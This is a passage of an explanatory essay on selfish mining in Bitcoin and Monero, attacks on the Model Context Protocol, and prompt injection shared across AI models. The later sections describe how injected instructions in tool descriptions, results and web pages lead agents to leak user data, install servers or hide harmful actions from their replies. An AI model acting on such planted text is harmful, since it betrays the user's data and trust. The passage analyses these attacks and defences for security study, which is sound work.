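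The fast layer would use a protocol from the *Goldfish* (2022) family. In Goldfish, votes expire after one slot, so an attacker cannot save them up, and validators collect incoming votes in a buffer so that a last-minute message cannot split them. The proof that honest blocks stay in the chain assumes that messages arrive within a known time. If the network fails, the fast layer could still lose blocks that are not final.

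Ethereum's researchers have moved towards this approach. According to the research firm Four Pillars, a roadmap Buterin published in July 2026 dropped a plan to speed up finality by shortening epochs. The roadmap instead calls for separating block production from finality and finalising blocks in a single round of voting, as part of six upgrades by 2029. The roadmap is not final, and Gasper remains in use. The next upgrade, Glamsterdam, is due on a public test network on 15 December 2026, but developers have not set a date for the live network, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum’s Glamsterdam Upgrade Set for Dec. 15 Hoodi Testnet Activation* (2026).

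## Does Bitcoin's design reward miners who withhold blocks?

Under Bitcoin's protocol, miners, who create the blocks, are supposed to publish each block as soon as they find it. In 2013 two researchers at Cornell University showed that a large enough group of miners earns more by temporarily withholding some blocks, the same tactic behind several of the attacks on Ethereum.

### How mining should work

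Bitcoin uses proof of work, in which miners compete to create the next block by hashing slightly different inputs until a result falls below a set value. There is no shortcut, so a miner with 10 per cent of the network's computing power finds about 10 per cent of the blocks. Every 2,016 blocks, or about two weeks, the protocol adjusts the difficulty so that the chain grows by one block every ten minutes on average. Most miners join a pool, whose members work together and share the income.

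A block's creator receives new bitcoins and transaction fees only if the block ends up in the main chain. When the chain forks, miners work on the longest branch, or the one they heard of first if there is a tie, and the network eventually discards the other.

A miner who delays publishing a block risks losing the reward to a competing block. Eyal and Sirer (2013) proved in *Majority is not Enough* that miners can still earn more than their proportional share by strategically withholding blocks, which is called selfish mining. Until then, most people had believed that publishing at once was the best policy and that miners would earn in proportion to their computing power. Bahack discovered a version of selfish mining independently, according to *On Subversive Miner Strategies and Block Withholding Attack in Bitcoin Digital Currency* (2014).

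### The strategy, state by state

A selfish pool builds on its own secret blocks while everyone else works on the public chain. Its next move depends on its lead, the number of blocks by which the secret branch is ahead:

| Lead | If the pool finds the next block | If another miner finds it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The pool keeps it secret, and the lead becomes 1 | Everyone builds on the new block |
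| 1 | The lead becomes 2 | The pool publishes its block, which creates a tie |
| Tie | The pool publishes it and earns two blocks | Each side earns one block if the finder built on the pool's block; otherwise the others earn two |
| 2 | The lead becomes 3 | The pool publishes both its blocks, wins by one and earns two |
| 3 or more | The lead grows by one | The pool publishes its oldest secret block, which will earn a reward, and the lead shrinks by one |

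The pool risks its own work only when it is one block ahead. Once it is two ahead, the other miners are wasting effort on blocks that the network will discard.

Let α be the pool's share of all computing power, and γ the share of the honest miners' power that works on the pool's block during a tie. Eyal and Sirer calculated how often the system is in each state, multiplied by the rewards in the table, and obtained the pool's share of the main chain:

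R = [α(1 − α)²(4α + γ(1 − 2α)) − α³] / [1 − α(1 + (2 − α)α)]

The pool earns more than its fair share if R is greater than α. For a pool with less than half of the computing power, this happens when:

α > (1 − γ)/(3 − 2γ)

With α = 0.4 and γ = 0, the numerator of R is 0.4 × 0.36 × 1.6 − 0.064 = 0.1664 and the denominator is 1 − 0.4 × 1.64 = 0.344. The pool therefore receives about 48 per cent of the rewards with 40 per cent of the computing power. Of every 1,000 blocks, the pool finds 400 and other miners find 600. About 341 of the pool's blocks and 364 of the other miners' blocks reach the main chain, so the pool loses about 15 per cent of its blocks while the others lose about 39 per cent.

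| Pool's share of computing power | Share of rewards if γ = 0 | If γ = 1/2 | If γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.6% | 7.2% | 10.9% |
| 25% | 19.5% | 25.0% | 30.5% |
| 40% | 48.4% | 52.6% | 56.7% |
| *Threshold for profit* | *33.3%* | *25%* | *0%* |

Eyal and Sirer argued that the pool could bring γ close to 1, even though it publishes its block only after hearing of a rival. It would run many computers that do no mining, which would detect a rival block early, refuse to pass it on and spread the pool's block instead.

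### A flaw of incentives

Selfish mining requires no bug in anyone's program. The honest miners' software correctly follows the longest chain, and every block the pool publishes is valid. The pool breaks the rules only by publishing blocks late, and others cannot prove that it did so deliberately, because a slow connection can also delay a block.

Bitcoin's rules call for the safe behaviour, but its rewards can favour withholding blocks. The rules therefore neither require nor permit the flaw in the sense used for the other protocols. Economists call a system incentive-compatible if participants do best by following its rules. Checking that programs follow the rules cannot show that a system has this property.

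Adding another correct client would not remove the reward for withholding blocks. If half of the honest miners switched to an independently written program with the same rules, that program would also abandon the shorter branch when the pool published a longer one, so α and γ, and therefore the pool's income, would stay the same. The pool can write its own software, whatever the others run. A client with a different rule for ties could lower γ, but even with γ = 0, a pool with more than a third of the computing power would profit from withholding.

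Eyal and Sirer also warned that a pool withholding blocks could keep growing once it passed the threshold. Each member's income would rise with the pool's size, so miners would have a reason to join until the pool had a majority and could decide which transactions Bitcoin accepts. That has not happened, although some pools already had more than a quarter of the computing power in 2013, and at times more than a third.

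### Why might a miner hold back?

One reason is that selfish mining loses money at first. In the example above, the pool gets 341 blocks into the chain where honest mining would have given it 400. It profits only after the difficulty falls to compensate for the discarded blocks. The first 2,016 blocks take about 20 days instead of 14, and the pool ends that period about 169 blocks short. It then gains about that many every two weeks, so it breaks even after roughly 34 days. *Profit lag and alternate network mining* (2020) analyzes a case in which breaking even takes about ten weeks. The delay is a serious obstacle for a pool whose members can leave, but it does not remove the eventual profit.

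Withholding blocks also risks detection. Eyal and Sirer replied that a pool can publish from different network addresses and collect rewards at different Bitcoin addresses. This can hide who is responsible, but not the high share of discarded blocks, which in the example is almost 30 per cent of all blocks found. A participant in the forum discussion *Where does the 33.33% threshold for selfish mining come from?* counted only 22 discarded blocks over a recent stretch of 39,240, though some had probably gone unrecorded.

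Miners also have a stake in the currency's value, which an attack could damage. Eyal and Sirer accepted that some miners would choose not to attack in order to protect the system, but expected few to do so. This deterrent is weaker for an attacker with income from elsewhere, including one who benefits if the currency loses value.

The Bitcoin developer Peter Todd objected in 2015 that a miner with over 30 per cent of the computing power is already close to a majority, so a lower threshold for selfish mining makes little difference. Sirer (2015) answered that selfish mining is a guaranteed win at 34 per cent and that nobody knew the exact share at which it becomes profitable. Sirer's reply is stronger, since pools had reached a third of the computing power without reaching half.

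### Better strategies

In *Optimal Selfish Mining Strategies in Bitcoin* (2015), Sapirshtein, Sompolinsky and Zohar used an algorithm to search for the most profitable strategy. It starts with a guess, ρ, at the largest share of the chain an attacker could win. It awards 1 − ρ points for each of the attacker's accepted blocks, subtracts ρ points for each accepted block from other miners, and finds the strategy with the best average score. The algorithm then raises ρ if that score is positive or lowers it if negative, and repeats the search until the score is close to zero.

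The improvement was small. With γ = 0, a miner with a third of the mining power breaks even under Eyal and Sirer's strategy and earns 33.7 per cent of the rewards under the best one. Under the better strategies, the miner sometimes keeps working on a secret branch that has fallen behind, hoping to catch up.

In a model with network delays, Sapirshtein and colleagues found no safe threshold. If an accidental fork has grown long and a small miner's branch is one block behind, the miner would lose all its blocks on that branch by giving up, so it does better to keep mining on it a little longer. But long accidental forks are very rare, so small miners have only a tiny incentive to deviate.

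They also showed that a miner who profits from selfish mining can attempt double spending at no extra cost. The miner makes a payment on the public chain and leaves it out of the secret branch, so the payment disappears if the secret branch replaces the public one.

### Suspicion on Bitcoin, a campaign on Monero

*Two block reorg at height 941880* (b10c, 2026) records that on 23 March 2026 the mining pool Foundry found seven Bitcoin blocks in a row and displaced two blocks by the pools AntPool and ViaBTC. A pool with 30 per cent of the computing power would find at least seven blocks in a row by chance about every 45 days. According to an article carried by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, Foundry also worked briefly on its rivals' blocks before returning to its own, which a pool with a secret branch would have no reason to do. *Mining Pool Behavior during Forks* (b10c, 2024) had earlier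 reported Foundry switching to its own block in a tie. This departs slightly from the rule of working on the block received first, but it does not involve withholding.

The best-documented campaign was on Monero, a proof-of-work currency that hides who pays whom. In 2025 Qubic, another blockchain project, attracted miners to its Monero pool by offering them more than ordinary mining. It sold the coins they mined and used the proceeds to buy back and destroy its own tokens, according to Coin Metrics' *Monero's Stress Test & The Risks to PoW Security*.

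That August, Qubic announced that it had taken over Monero with more than 51 per cent of the computing power. A sponsored release in The Defiant, *Qubic Overtakes Monero's Hash Rate in Live "51% Takeover Demo"*, presented this as a demonstration of selfish mining. But Qubic's own figures for a 24-hour period, reported by Coinspeaker, showed that it mined 251 of 699 blocks, or 36 per cent. The Qubic community then hired Deshe, one of its harshest critics, to check the data. Deshe's *The Qubic Minority Report* verified 250 of the 699 blocks and concluded that Qubic had at least 28 per cent of the power and that a majority was implausible.

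Lee and Kim's *Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero* (2025) covers the campaign up to mid-October. They identified Qubic's blocks from network records, data collected by Monero users, and keys that Qubic disclosed afterwards. Qubic found 13,782 (23 per cent) of the 58,944 blocks they observed. Its share passed 50 per cent in some hours but never reached 51 per cent over a whole day.

Qubic earned less than it would have by mining honestly. During the ten periods of apparent selfish mining, it averaged 28.3 per cent of the computing power, and γ was close to zero because its withheld blocks usually reached other miners late. For these values the formula predicts 24.6 per cent of the main chain, and Qubic got 25.8 per cent. Monero adjusts its difficulty much faster than Bitcoin does, so Qubic recovered some of the loss between these periods. It still ended with 11,045 blocks, 4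 per cent fewer than the 11,505 expected from honest mining. Eleven times it mined two blocks on the same predecessor, so its own blocks competed with each other.

These results fit Eyal and Sirer's theory, which predicts a loss for a pool below the threshold. They provide much less evidence about a pool above it. In the five periods when Qubic's estimated share of the mining power exceeded a third, its share of the main chain was higher than its share of the power in two periods, equal in one and lower in two. Each period covered only a few hundred blocks, so luck played a large part.

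Qubic disrupted Monero even without making a profit. On 14 September, it released a branch it had kept secret, which replaced 18 blocks and invalidated 117 transactions, ForkLog reported. The exchange Kraken had paused Monero deposits in August, according to DL News. Yet Monero's price fell by only 1 per cent between 1 August and 17 October, while Qubic's token lost 43 per cent. Lee and Kim suggest that part of the reward may have been publicity, which the formula does not include.

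### Proposed repairs

Eyal and Sirer proposed that miners choose at random between branches of equal length. If every honest miner did this, γ would be 1/2 and the threshold 25 per cent. If only 40 per cent of the honest power used the rule and the pool won every tie among the rest, γ would be 0.8 and the threshold about 14 per cent, compared with zero without the rule.

In *Prevent 'Selfish mining' vulnerability (Eyal & Sirer 2013)*, a request to change Bitcoin's main client, the developer Gregory Maxwell objected that choosing randomly between tied blocks would reward delay. A block that arrives late loses the tie under the existing rule but would have an even chance under the new one. Sapirshtein and colleagues later confirmed part of this concern. For a pool that would have had γ = 1/2 anyway, the change lowers the threshold from 25 to 23.2 per cent, because the pool can force a tie with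 a block it finds after its rival's. Another developer closed the request in 2018.

Other proposals penalise late blocks directly. A selfish miner has to timestamp a block before knowing when to release it, so honest miners could distrust blocks whose timestamps don't match their arrival times. This requires accurate clocks and some way to allow for genuine network failures.

During Qubic's campaign, the developer tevador proposed a related rule for Monero in *Selfish mining mitigations (Publish or Perish)*. In *Share or Perish (selfish mining mitigation)*, tevador then acknowledged that the rule's default setting could not prevent deep reorganisations like the recent ones, and that a stricter setting risked splitting the network. *Share or Perish* replaces it with a rule that counts additional proofs of work when choosing between branches but does not change the rewards.

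Monero's users also monitored Qubic's internal network, reconstructed some of its secret blocks and published them early. Qubic encrypted its messages and later withheld some of the transactions, so that nobody else could assemble a complete block in time. Lee and Kim could not establish whether the early releases reduced Qubic's income.

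## What happens when many AI agents share one tool interface?

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, is a standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data. It relies on tool providers to cooperate, much as Bitcoin's rules rely on miners to publish their blocks promptly, although nobody can force them to. Researchers have argued over whether attacks on MCP users come from the specification, the libraries that implement it or the applications built on those libraries.

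### Hosts, clients and servers

The application that a person uses, such as a chat program or a code editor, is the host. It contains MCP clients, which handle the connections to servers. A server is a program that offers tools or data, for example a file search or a company's database. A typical exchange has four steps:

1. The client asks the server for its list of tools. Each tool has a name, a description in ordinary language and a list of the inputs it needs.
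2. The host adds the descriptions to the text that the language model reads.
3. The model chooses a tool, and the client sends the request to the server.
4. The server returns a result, and the host adds this to the model's text too.

Whoever runs the server therefore supplies text that the model reads in steps 2 and 4. They can use it for prompt injection, in which an AI system wrongly follows text in its input data as an instruction. A weather server might add a request to its forecast, asking the model to find the user's tax return and send it to a stranger. Language models don't reliably separate such text from the user's requests.

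Anthropic donated the Model Context Protocol to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025. OpenAI, Google and most major AI coding tools have adopted it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol has critical security flaw exposed*. Developers mostly use it through software development kits (SDKs), libraries that handle the protocol's messages. The project's July 2026 release announcement reported almost half a billion monthly downloads of the four main SDKs (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The number of developers is much smaller, because automated systems often download the same library repeatedly.

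### Does the protocol make attacks easier?

Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Breaking the Protocol*, blamed the specification itself. They alleged three flaws:

- A server describes its own abilities, and the client has no way to verify them.
- A feature called sampling lets a server send the client a prompt and ask for the model's answer. The server can label the prompt as coming from the user, and the specification does not require the host to show where it really came from.
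- When a host connects to several servers, text from all of them reaches the same model. A malicious weather server can therefore influence what the model does with an honest file server.

The complaint about unverified abilities is the weakest. Maloyan and Namiot give the example of a server that claims only to offer data and later uses sampling. But in MCP the client declares whether it supports sampling, as the capability list in *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging* (Van Gent, 2026) shows, so a client that does not support it can refuse the server's requests.

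Maloyan and Namiot prepared 847 attack scenarios, adapting 710 from two existing collections and writing the other 137 for features of MCP. To measure the protocol's effect, they ran the attacks on agents that used tools through MCP and on agents that called equivalent tools directly.

| Attack | Success without MCP | Success with MCP | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in data | 31.2% | 47.8% | 16.6 |
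| Manipulated tool results | 28.4% | 52.1% | 23.7 |
| One server attacking through another | 19.7% | 61.3% | 41.6 |
| Sampling | No equivalent | 67.2% | None |
| Overall | 26.4% | 52.8% | 26.4 |

The paper's abstract gives the increase as 23 to 41 per cent, but the differences in its results range from 16.6 to 41.6 percentage points. Sampling attacks have no equivalent without MCP, but they do not explain the overall doubling, because the simple average of the three comparable rows also about doubles, from 26.4 per cent without MCP to 53.7 per cent with it.

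The cause of the increase is less clear. Maloyan and Namiot kept the tools, the injected text and the prompting strategy the same in both conditions. A language model receives only the text that the host builds from the protocol's messages, so it is puzzling that an instruction hidden in a document succeeded much more often when the document arrived through MCP. The difference may come from how the test program assembled the text, which another host could do differently.

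The tests used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, all from 2024, and the 2024 version of the specification, so the success rates are weak evidence about the agents of late 2026. The rates also varied by model, with sampling attacks succeeding 58 per cent of the time against Claude and 71 to 72 per cent against the other two.

Attacks that cross from one server to another are easier to explain, because they need text from several sources in one place. Attacks succeeded 47.8 per cent of the time when the malicious server was the only one connected, and 78.3 per cent of the time when four other servers were also connected. Extra servers give the attacker more to reach, even if their own code has no bugs.

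A host could prevent this by keeping the servers' data apart, but many useful tasks combine them. An agent may have to read a settings file through one server before it can query a database through another. Maloyan and Namiot measured this trade-off:

| Rule for data passing between servers | Successful cross-server attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 61.3% | 94.2% |
| The user must approve it | 31.7% | 87.4% |
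| Forbidden | 8.7% | 61.8% |

Forbidding the flow stopped most of the attacks but also about a third of the tasks that agents had previously completed. Instructing the model never to pass data between servers without confirmation was much less effective and reduced the attack success rate only to 47.2 per cent.

Maloyan and Namiot also proposed an extension, AttestMCP, which adds server certificates, authenticated messages and user approval for data passing between servers. They report that it cut the overall success rate of attacks to 12.4 per cent. For cross-server attacks they report 8.7 per cent, the same as under a complete ban on passing data between servers, although AttestMCP by default only asks the user to approve each transfer. The evaluation assumed that users review each request carefully, but Maloyan and Namiot concede that people may start clicking "Allow" out of habit.

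In the classification used so far, the lack of isolation is a permitted flaw, because a host can separate its servers, or ask before data passes between them, and still conform to the specification. But its maker then has to sell a less capable agent, much as a processor maker could have avoided Spectre by selling a slower chip.

### Ten libraries, different omissions

The official SDKs also differ in which parts of the specification they implement. Yang, Bai and Lu (2026), in *Compatibility at a Cost*, checked the SDKs for ten programming languages against the 275 clauses they counted in a 2025 version of the specification. Only 59 clauses are unconditional requirements. Another 78 are requirements that apply in particular situations, such as when a server uses HTTP, and 138 use weaker words such as SHOULD or MAY.

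About half of the clauses are optional in the usual sense. Yang and colleagues describe 78.5 per cent as optional, which is too broad because it includes conditional MUSTs, and these still bind every program in the situations they cover.

The tool reduces each SDK's code to a list of functions and the conditions under which the program calls them. A language model then reads the code relevant to each clause of the specification and judges whether the SDK implements it. In 2,750 checks, the tool reported 1,270 omissions, from 80 in the Go SDK to more than 200 in the PHP SDK.

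Yang and colleagues' counts do not support their view that optional wording is the main cause of the omissions. Across ten SDKs, the tool reported omissions in 275 of 590 checks for the 59 unconditional clauses, or 47 per cent. For the remaining clauses, it reported omissions in 995 of 2,160 checks, or 46 per cent. SDK developers apparently left out binding requirements about as often as the others, so replacing SHOULD with MUST might change little unless somebody tests the result.

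The tool also makes mistakes. Experts checked 20 reported omissions and 20 reported implementations for each SDK. On average, 14 per cent of the reported omissions were false alarms, and 13.5 per cent of the reported implementations were actually missing. For Python, 35 per cent of the reported omissions were false alarms, which suggests that about 60 of its 93 were real. A separate step, also using a language model, labelled 1,265 of the 1,270 omissions exploitable, so the label is weak evidence that an omission is dangerous.

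Under the specification, a server that has declared support for change notifications SHOULD send one when its list of tools changes. The TypeScript SDK did this automatically when a developer updated a tool. The Python SDK had a function for sending the notification but did not call it when a developer added a tool. Yang and colleagues warn that a server could win a user's trust with a harmless tool description, then replace it with malicious instructions without notifying the client.

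Fixing the Python SDK would help honest developers keep clients up to date, but it would not stop this attack. The operator of a malicious server can remove the notification from its code, whichever SDK the server uses. So the client has to protect its user, for instance by comparing each description with the one the user approved. The project's security team confirmed the report but said only that servers should declare such changes "as a best practice".

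Another omission was in the Python SDK's client code. Under the specification, a client MUST NOT send a server an access token unless it was issued by that server's authorization server, the service that handles its logins. The SDK checked that a token existed and had not expired, but not who had issued it. Its maintainers gave the fix their highest priority.

Yang and colleagues filed only 26 reports, of which the maintainers acknowledged 20 and gave five high priority. The maintainers marked five more as duplicates of a plan for conformance testing and invited the researchers to contribute tests to it. The project now requires a matching test in the conformance suite before a proposal to change the standard can become final, according to its post on the release candidate (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

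Having ten SDKs limits the damage from an error in any one of them. But an agent's user rarely knows which language a server is written in, so they cannot tell which safeguards it lacks.

### Who is responsible for a dangerous command?

A larger dispute began in April 2026 over servers that run on the same machine as the client. The application gives the SDK a command, which the SDK runs to start the server as an ordinary program. The client then exchanges messages with the server through that program's standard input and output, a method called stdio.

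Researchers at the security company OX Security noticed the danger in GPT Researcher, an AI research tool that let users enter the command for starting an MCP server. Any command a user entered ran on the machine hosting the tool. If the command did not start an MCP server, the SDK reported an error, but only after running it.

OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* calls this a design flaw in all of Anthropic's official SDKs. The company lists ten affected products, three of which had patches, and its researchers ran commands on six live commercial platforms. Those demonstrations are stronger evidence than the company's estimate of up to 200,000 vulnerable installations. OX Security sells products that detect the problem, so it has a reason to emphasise the scale.

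ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* reports that Anthropic told the company this was expected behaviour and not a valid vulnerability, because it "requires explicit user permission for the file change". That answer suits a code editor that shows its user a change to the settings file and waits for approval, but not a website where a stranger enters the command without the machine owner's approval.

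Among code editors, OX Security considers Windsurf, Cursor, VS Code, Claude Code and Gemini CLI vulnerable, but found that only Windsurf could be attacked with no action by the user. Windsurf's agent could follow instructions hidden in a web page, add a server to its settings without showing the change, and immediately run the server's command.

The specification is the least to blame for these attacks. Stdio is meant to start a local program, and nothing in the protocol requires an application to accept the command from a stranger. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* requires clients that offer one-click installation to show the user the complete command and get their approval before running it. It also recommends running local servers in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what a program can reach.

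The most serious mistake was in the applications, which passed untrusted input to a function that runs commands. Each developer could have avoided it independently, for example by letting users choose only from complete, prewritten commands. The attacks therefore exploited a shared implementation error.

Yet the SDKs made the error easy to commit and gave no warning. According to OX Security, frameworks such as LangChain passed the command on unchanged, which meant that many seemingly independent products used the same launcher. Similarly, many of the vendors affected by the 2008 DNS flaw were distributing the same software, BIND.

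OX Security suggested that the SDKs refuse arbitrary commands unless the developer switches on an option with "unsafe" in its name. This would have taken little effort and made the risk obvious, though it would not have stopped a careless developer. OX Security also suggested a list of permitted programs, which would protect less. The AI platform Flowise already had such a list, and the researchers bypassed it by using a permitted program to start another program.

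Anthropic did not change the protocol, but it updated its security guidance to advise caution with stdio. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* says that the stdio transport "is not a sandbox" and that a malicious local server can run any code once the client starts it. It also says that many MCP vulnerabilities come from patterns or specified behaviour that several SDKs share. When somebody reports a flaw in one SDK, its maintainers are expected to check whether others have it and coordinate the fixes, an arrangement that the researchers who found the HTTP/2 Bomb did not have.

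### The revision of July 2026

The project published a new version of the specification on 28 July 2026. The largest change removed the opening handshake and the sessions that followed it, so each request carries everything a server needs to answer it. Several smaller changes concern security.

One is a defence against a mix-up attack on OAuth, the standard that MCP uses for logins. With OAuth, the user logs in at an authorization server, which sends a temporary code to the client through the user's browser. The client then exchanges the code for a token that gives it access to the user's data. An attacker who runs one authorization server can try to obtain a code issued by another:

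1. The user connects the client to an MCP server that uses the attacker's authorization server. The client records that it expects a reply from there.
2. The attacker's server redirects the browser to an honest authorization server, where the user logs in and approves the request.
3. The honest server sends a code to the client. The client assumes that the code came from the attacker's server and sends it there to exchange for a token.
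4. The attacker exchanges the code at the honest server and gains access to the user's data.

PKCE, a common OAuth defence, requires the client to send a secret with the code to prove that it started the login. It doesn't help here, because the client sends both the secret and the code to the attacker.

The fix is to put the authorization server's name in the reply. The client compares this name with the one it recorded in step 1 and stops if they differ. The Selfie attack on TLS exploited a similar gap, in which a valid reply did not show who had sent it.

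OAuth specialists had known about the weakness for years. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, points out that none of the login problems the revision addresses are unique to MCP. But an MCP client may deal with many authorization servers and confuse one with another, which cannot happen in an ordinary application that uses only one. If a client used 20 servers, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of being malicious, the chance that at least one was malicious would be 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18 per cent.

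Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists new rules under which authorization servers SHOULD include their name in their replies, and clients MUST check the name if it is present. As with the repairs to TLS, the defence works only once both ends have adopted it, so a client gets no protection if the honest server omits its name. The project expects a future version to make clients reject replies without a name, and has asked operators to start sending it now.

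The revision also deprecated sampling, the feature in which a server sends prompts to the client's model. Van Gent, who wrote the proposal, gave low adoption and complexity as the reasons. Few clients had supported sampling, and a server that needs a language model can contact a provider directly. The proposal treats security as an additional benefit, describing the effect as "net positive" because sampling exposes clients to prompt injection and data theft.

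The release announcement promised that deprecated features would keep working for at least twelve months, but Model Context Protocol's documentation for its Python SDK warns that the old sampling call fails on a connection using the new version. A server must instead include its sampling request in the reply to a client's request. This prevents a server from sending a prompt when the client hasn't requested anything, but the server can still send one when the client uses its tools.

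Each tool list now also includes a time after which the client should consider it out of date, so the client can fetch a fresh copy without relying on the server to announce changes. The client still has to notice if a tool's description has become malicious.

Another change repeats the name of the requested tool in an HTTP header, so a company's gateway can approve or block a request without reading its body. A server must reject the request if the header and the body don't match, because otherwise the gateway could approve one tool while the server runs another (a parser differential).

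The list of changes includes no rule for isolating servers from each other, so hosts still decide how far to separate them. According to Model Context Protocol, the project's Security Interest Group is studying how a client could confirm a server's identity before using it. This could make impostors easier to detect, but a verified server could still return malicious text.

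## Do AI models from different makers share flaws of design and training?

The leading AI models from different makers all read instructions and data as one stream of text, which leaves them open to prompt injection. In a public competition, attackers got all 13 models to act on instructions planted in data. Models from different makers also tend to give the same wrong answers, though there is less evidence that shared training methods cause this.

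### One stream for instructions and data

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an older attack on websites. A vulnerable website pastes a visitor's input into a database command, and an attacker writes input that the database will partly run as a command. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which fix the command before adding the input, so the database never treats the input as instructions.

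The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that language models have no equivalent repair. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, explains that a model only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text so far. Nothing in that process separates commands from data. Developers can train a model to give some text priority, or can mark which parts are data, but these methods impose a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. He therefore thinks prompt injection may never be fully mitigated.

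David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using privileges the attacker lacks. He advises assuming that the trick will sometimes work and limiting the damage. For example, an agent reading a stranger's email should have no more privileges than the stranger.

Competing makers of AI models put instructions and data in one stream, though no specification requires it. It is a shared design habit, like speculative execution in processors.

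### Does a proof show that the flaw is permanent?

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, go further and argue that perfect prevention is mathematically impossible in certain systems. Their theorem applies under three conditions:

- The system processes trusted and untrusted text through the same internal representations.
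- It has no barrier between the two that an attacker cannot forge.
- Its decisions about matters such as using a tool come out of that same processing.

The first part of the argument concerns whether anyone could tell from the model's internal state where a piece of text came from. Let TV be the total variation distance between the states that trusted and untrusted text produce. It is 0 if the two sets of states are distributed identically and 1 if they never overlap. If both sources are equally common, even the best possible detector is wrong with probability:

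P = (1 − TV)/2

If TV is 0.98, for instance, the detector is wrong 1 per cent of the time. The argument therefore depends on TV being less than 1. This is certain at the model's input, where the word "send" has the same representation whoever wrote it. In later layers, the representation also reflects the surrounding text, and Pant and colleagues assume that TV is still less than 1. They support this assumption with successful attacks on existing models, which are reasonable evidence about those models but not about every model that could be built.

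The second part concerns Semantic-Faithful Control, which a system has if its decisions about tools, refusals and stored memories stay the same when an attacker re-encodes the content. Text can be encoded in unlimited ways and training covers a finite number of examples, so training alone cannot guarantee this property.

That is a good reason to distrust anyone who promises a perfect defence through training. But the property is not the same as resistance to prompt injection. A model that obeyed every planted instruction, whatever its encoding, would have the property, while one that obeyed none would still lack it if it refused some harmless documents because of their encoding. The theorem also gives no estimate of how often attacks succeed.

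### Enforcing the separation outside the model

The theorem exempts systems that decide on tool use outside the model. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, compare seven designs that move enforcement out of the model. Many of them track where data came from, which could work like this for an agent that pays bills:

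1. The user asks the agent to pay this month's invoices.
2. The agent reads an email from a stranger. An ordinary program labels everything taken from that email as untrusted.
3. The email misleads the model, which proposes a payment to the attacker's account.
4. The program sees that the account number has an untrusted label and blocks the payment.

The attacker still fools the model but gets no money. One such system, CaMeL, labels each value with its source and checks the labels whenever the agent uses a tool. On AgentDojo, a standard set of tasks and attacks, it completed 77 per cent of tasks under attack, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended agent, and no attack within its threat model succeeded. It needed almost three times as many tokens. Another system, Progent, checks each tool call against a list of permissions and reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9 to 1.0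 per cent. Developers can add Progent to an existing agent, whereas CaMeL requires them to rewrite it.

Most of these results come from fixed collections of attacks, which have misled researchers before. Nasr and colleagues retested twelve defences with attacks designed to defeat them. Researchers had reported almost no successful attacks against many of these defences, but in the new tests most of the twelve failed more than 90 per cent of the time.

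Narisetty and colleagues ran a similar test on Progent, using a small open model. Progent reduced the average attack success rate from 25.8 to 4.2 per cent, and an attack written to get around it succeeded 2.6 per cent of the time. This is encouraging, but they used only one attack template and a weak model. Progent also relies on a language model to write its permissions, which gives an attacker another target. And a program that checks actions cannot stop a misled model from giving its user a false summary.

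The makers of individual applications can add these defences without waiting for a new kind of model, so the flaw counts as permitted under the classification used so far. The defences often make an agent complete fewer tasks, as does isolating MCP servers from each other.

### A competition against 13 models

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports the results of a public competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with several AI developers and with government institutes in the UK and the US. In each of 41 scenarios, an agent worked on an ordinary task while the attacker controlled one piece of the data it read, such as an email or a comment in a program. To win, the attacker usually had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and keep any sign of it out of the agent's final reply.

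The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. Every model failed at least once. The success rate ranged from 0.5 per cent against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants succeeded against Opus in 13 of the 37 scenarios included in the final results and against Gemini in all 37.

The conditions favoured the attackers, who could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. The organisers also asked vendors to switch off their extra filters. But an attacker can try repeatedly. In a separate test of Opus 4.5 that Narisetty and colleagues cite, an automated attacker succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63 per cent with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the attacker would have succeeded at least once in a hundred attempts more than 99 per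 cent of the time, so some situations were much harder to exploit than others.

To find out whether the models shared weaknesses, Dziemian and colleagues took 2,679 successful attacks and ran them again on all the models that could process them. The table shows how often attacks that had first worked on one model worked on others:

| Model the attacks first worked on | Success against Claude Opus 4.5 | Success against other models |
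|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Not a transfer | 44–81% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 | 1–5% | More than 10% on each |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

Attacks that beat the strongest model usually worked on weaker ones too, but attacks that beat weaker models rarely worked on the strongest. One family of 63 nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Dziemian and colleagues suspect a shared weakness in how developers train models to follow instructions. They released 95 attacks that worked on Qwen, an open model, but not on any closed model. These attacks show that some weaknesses are specific to one model or a few. They don't show how common such weaknesses are, because the researchers selected them for failing to transfer.

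Participants could adapt an attack that had worked on one model before trying it on another, so the transfer rates may make the models look more alike than they are. The researchers also ran each attack only once per model, and many attacks failed when repeated on the model they had originally worked on, so a failed transfer may be due to chance.

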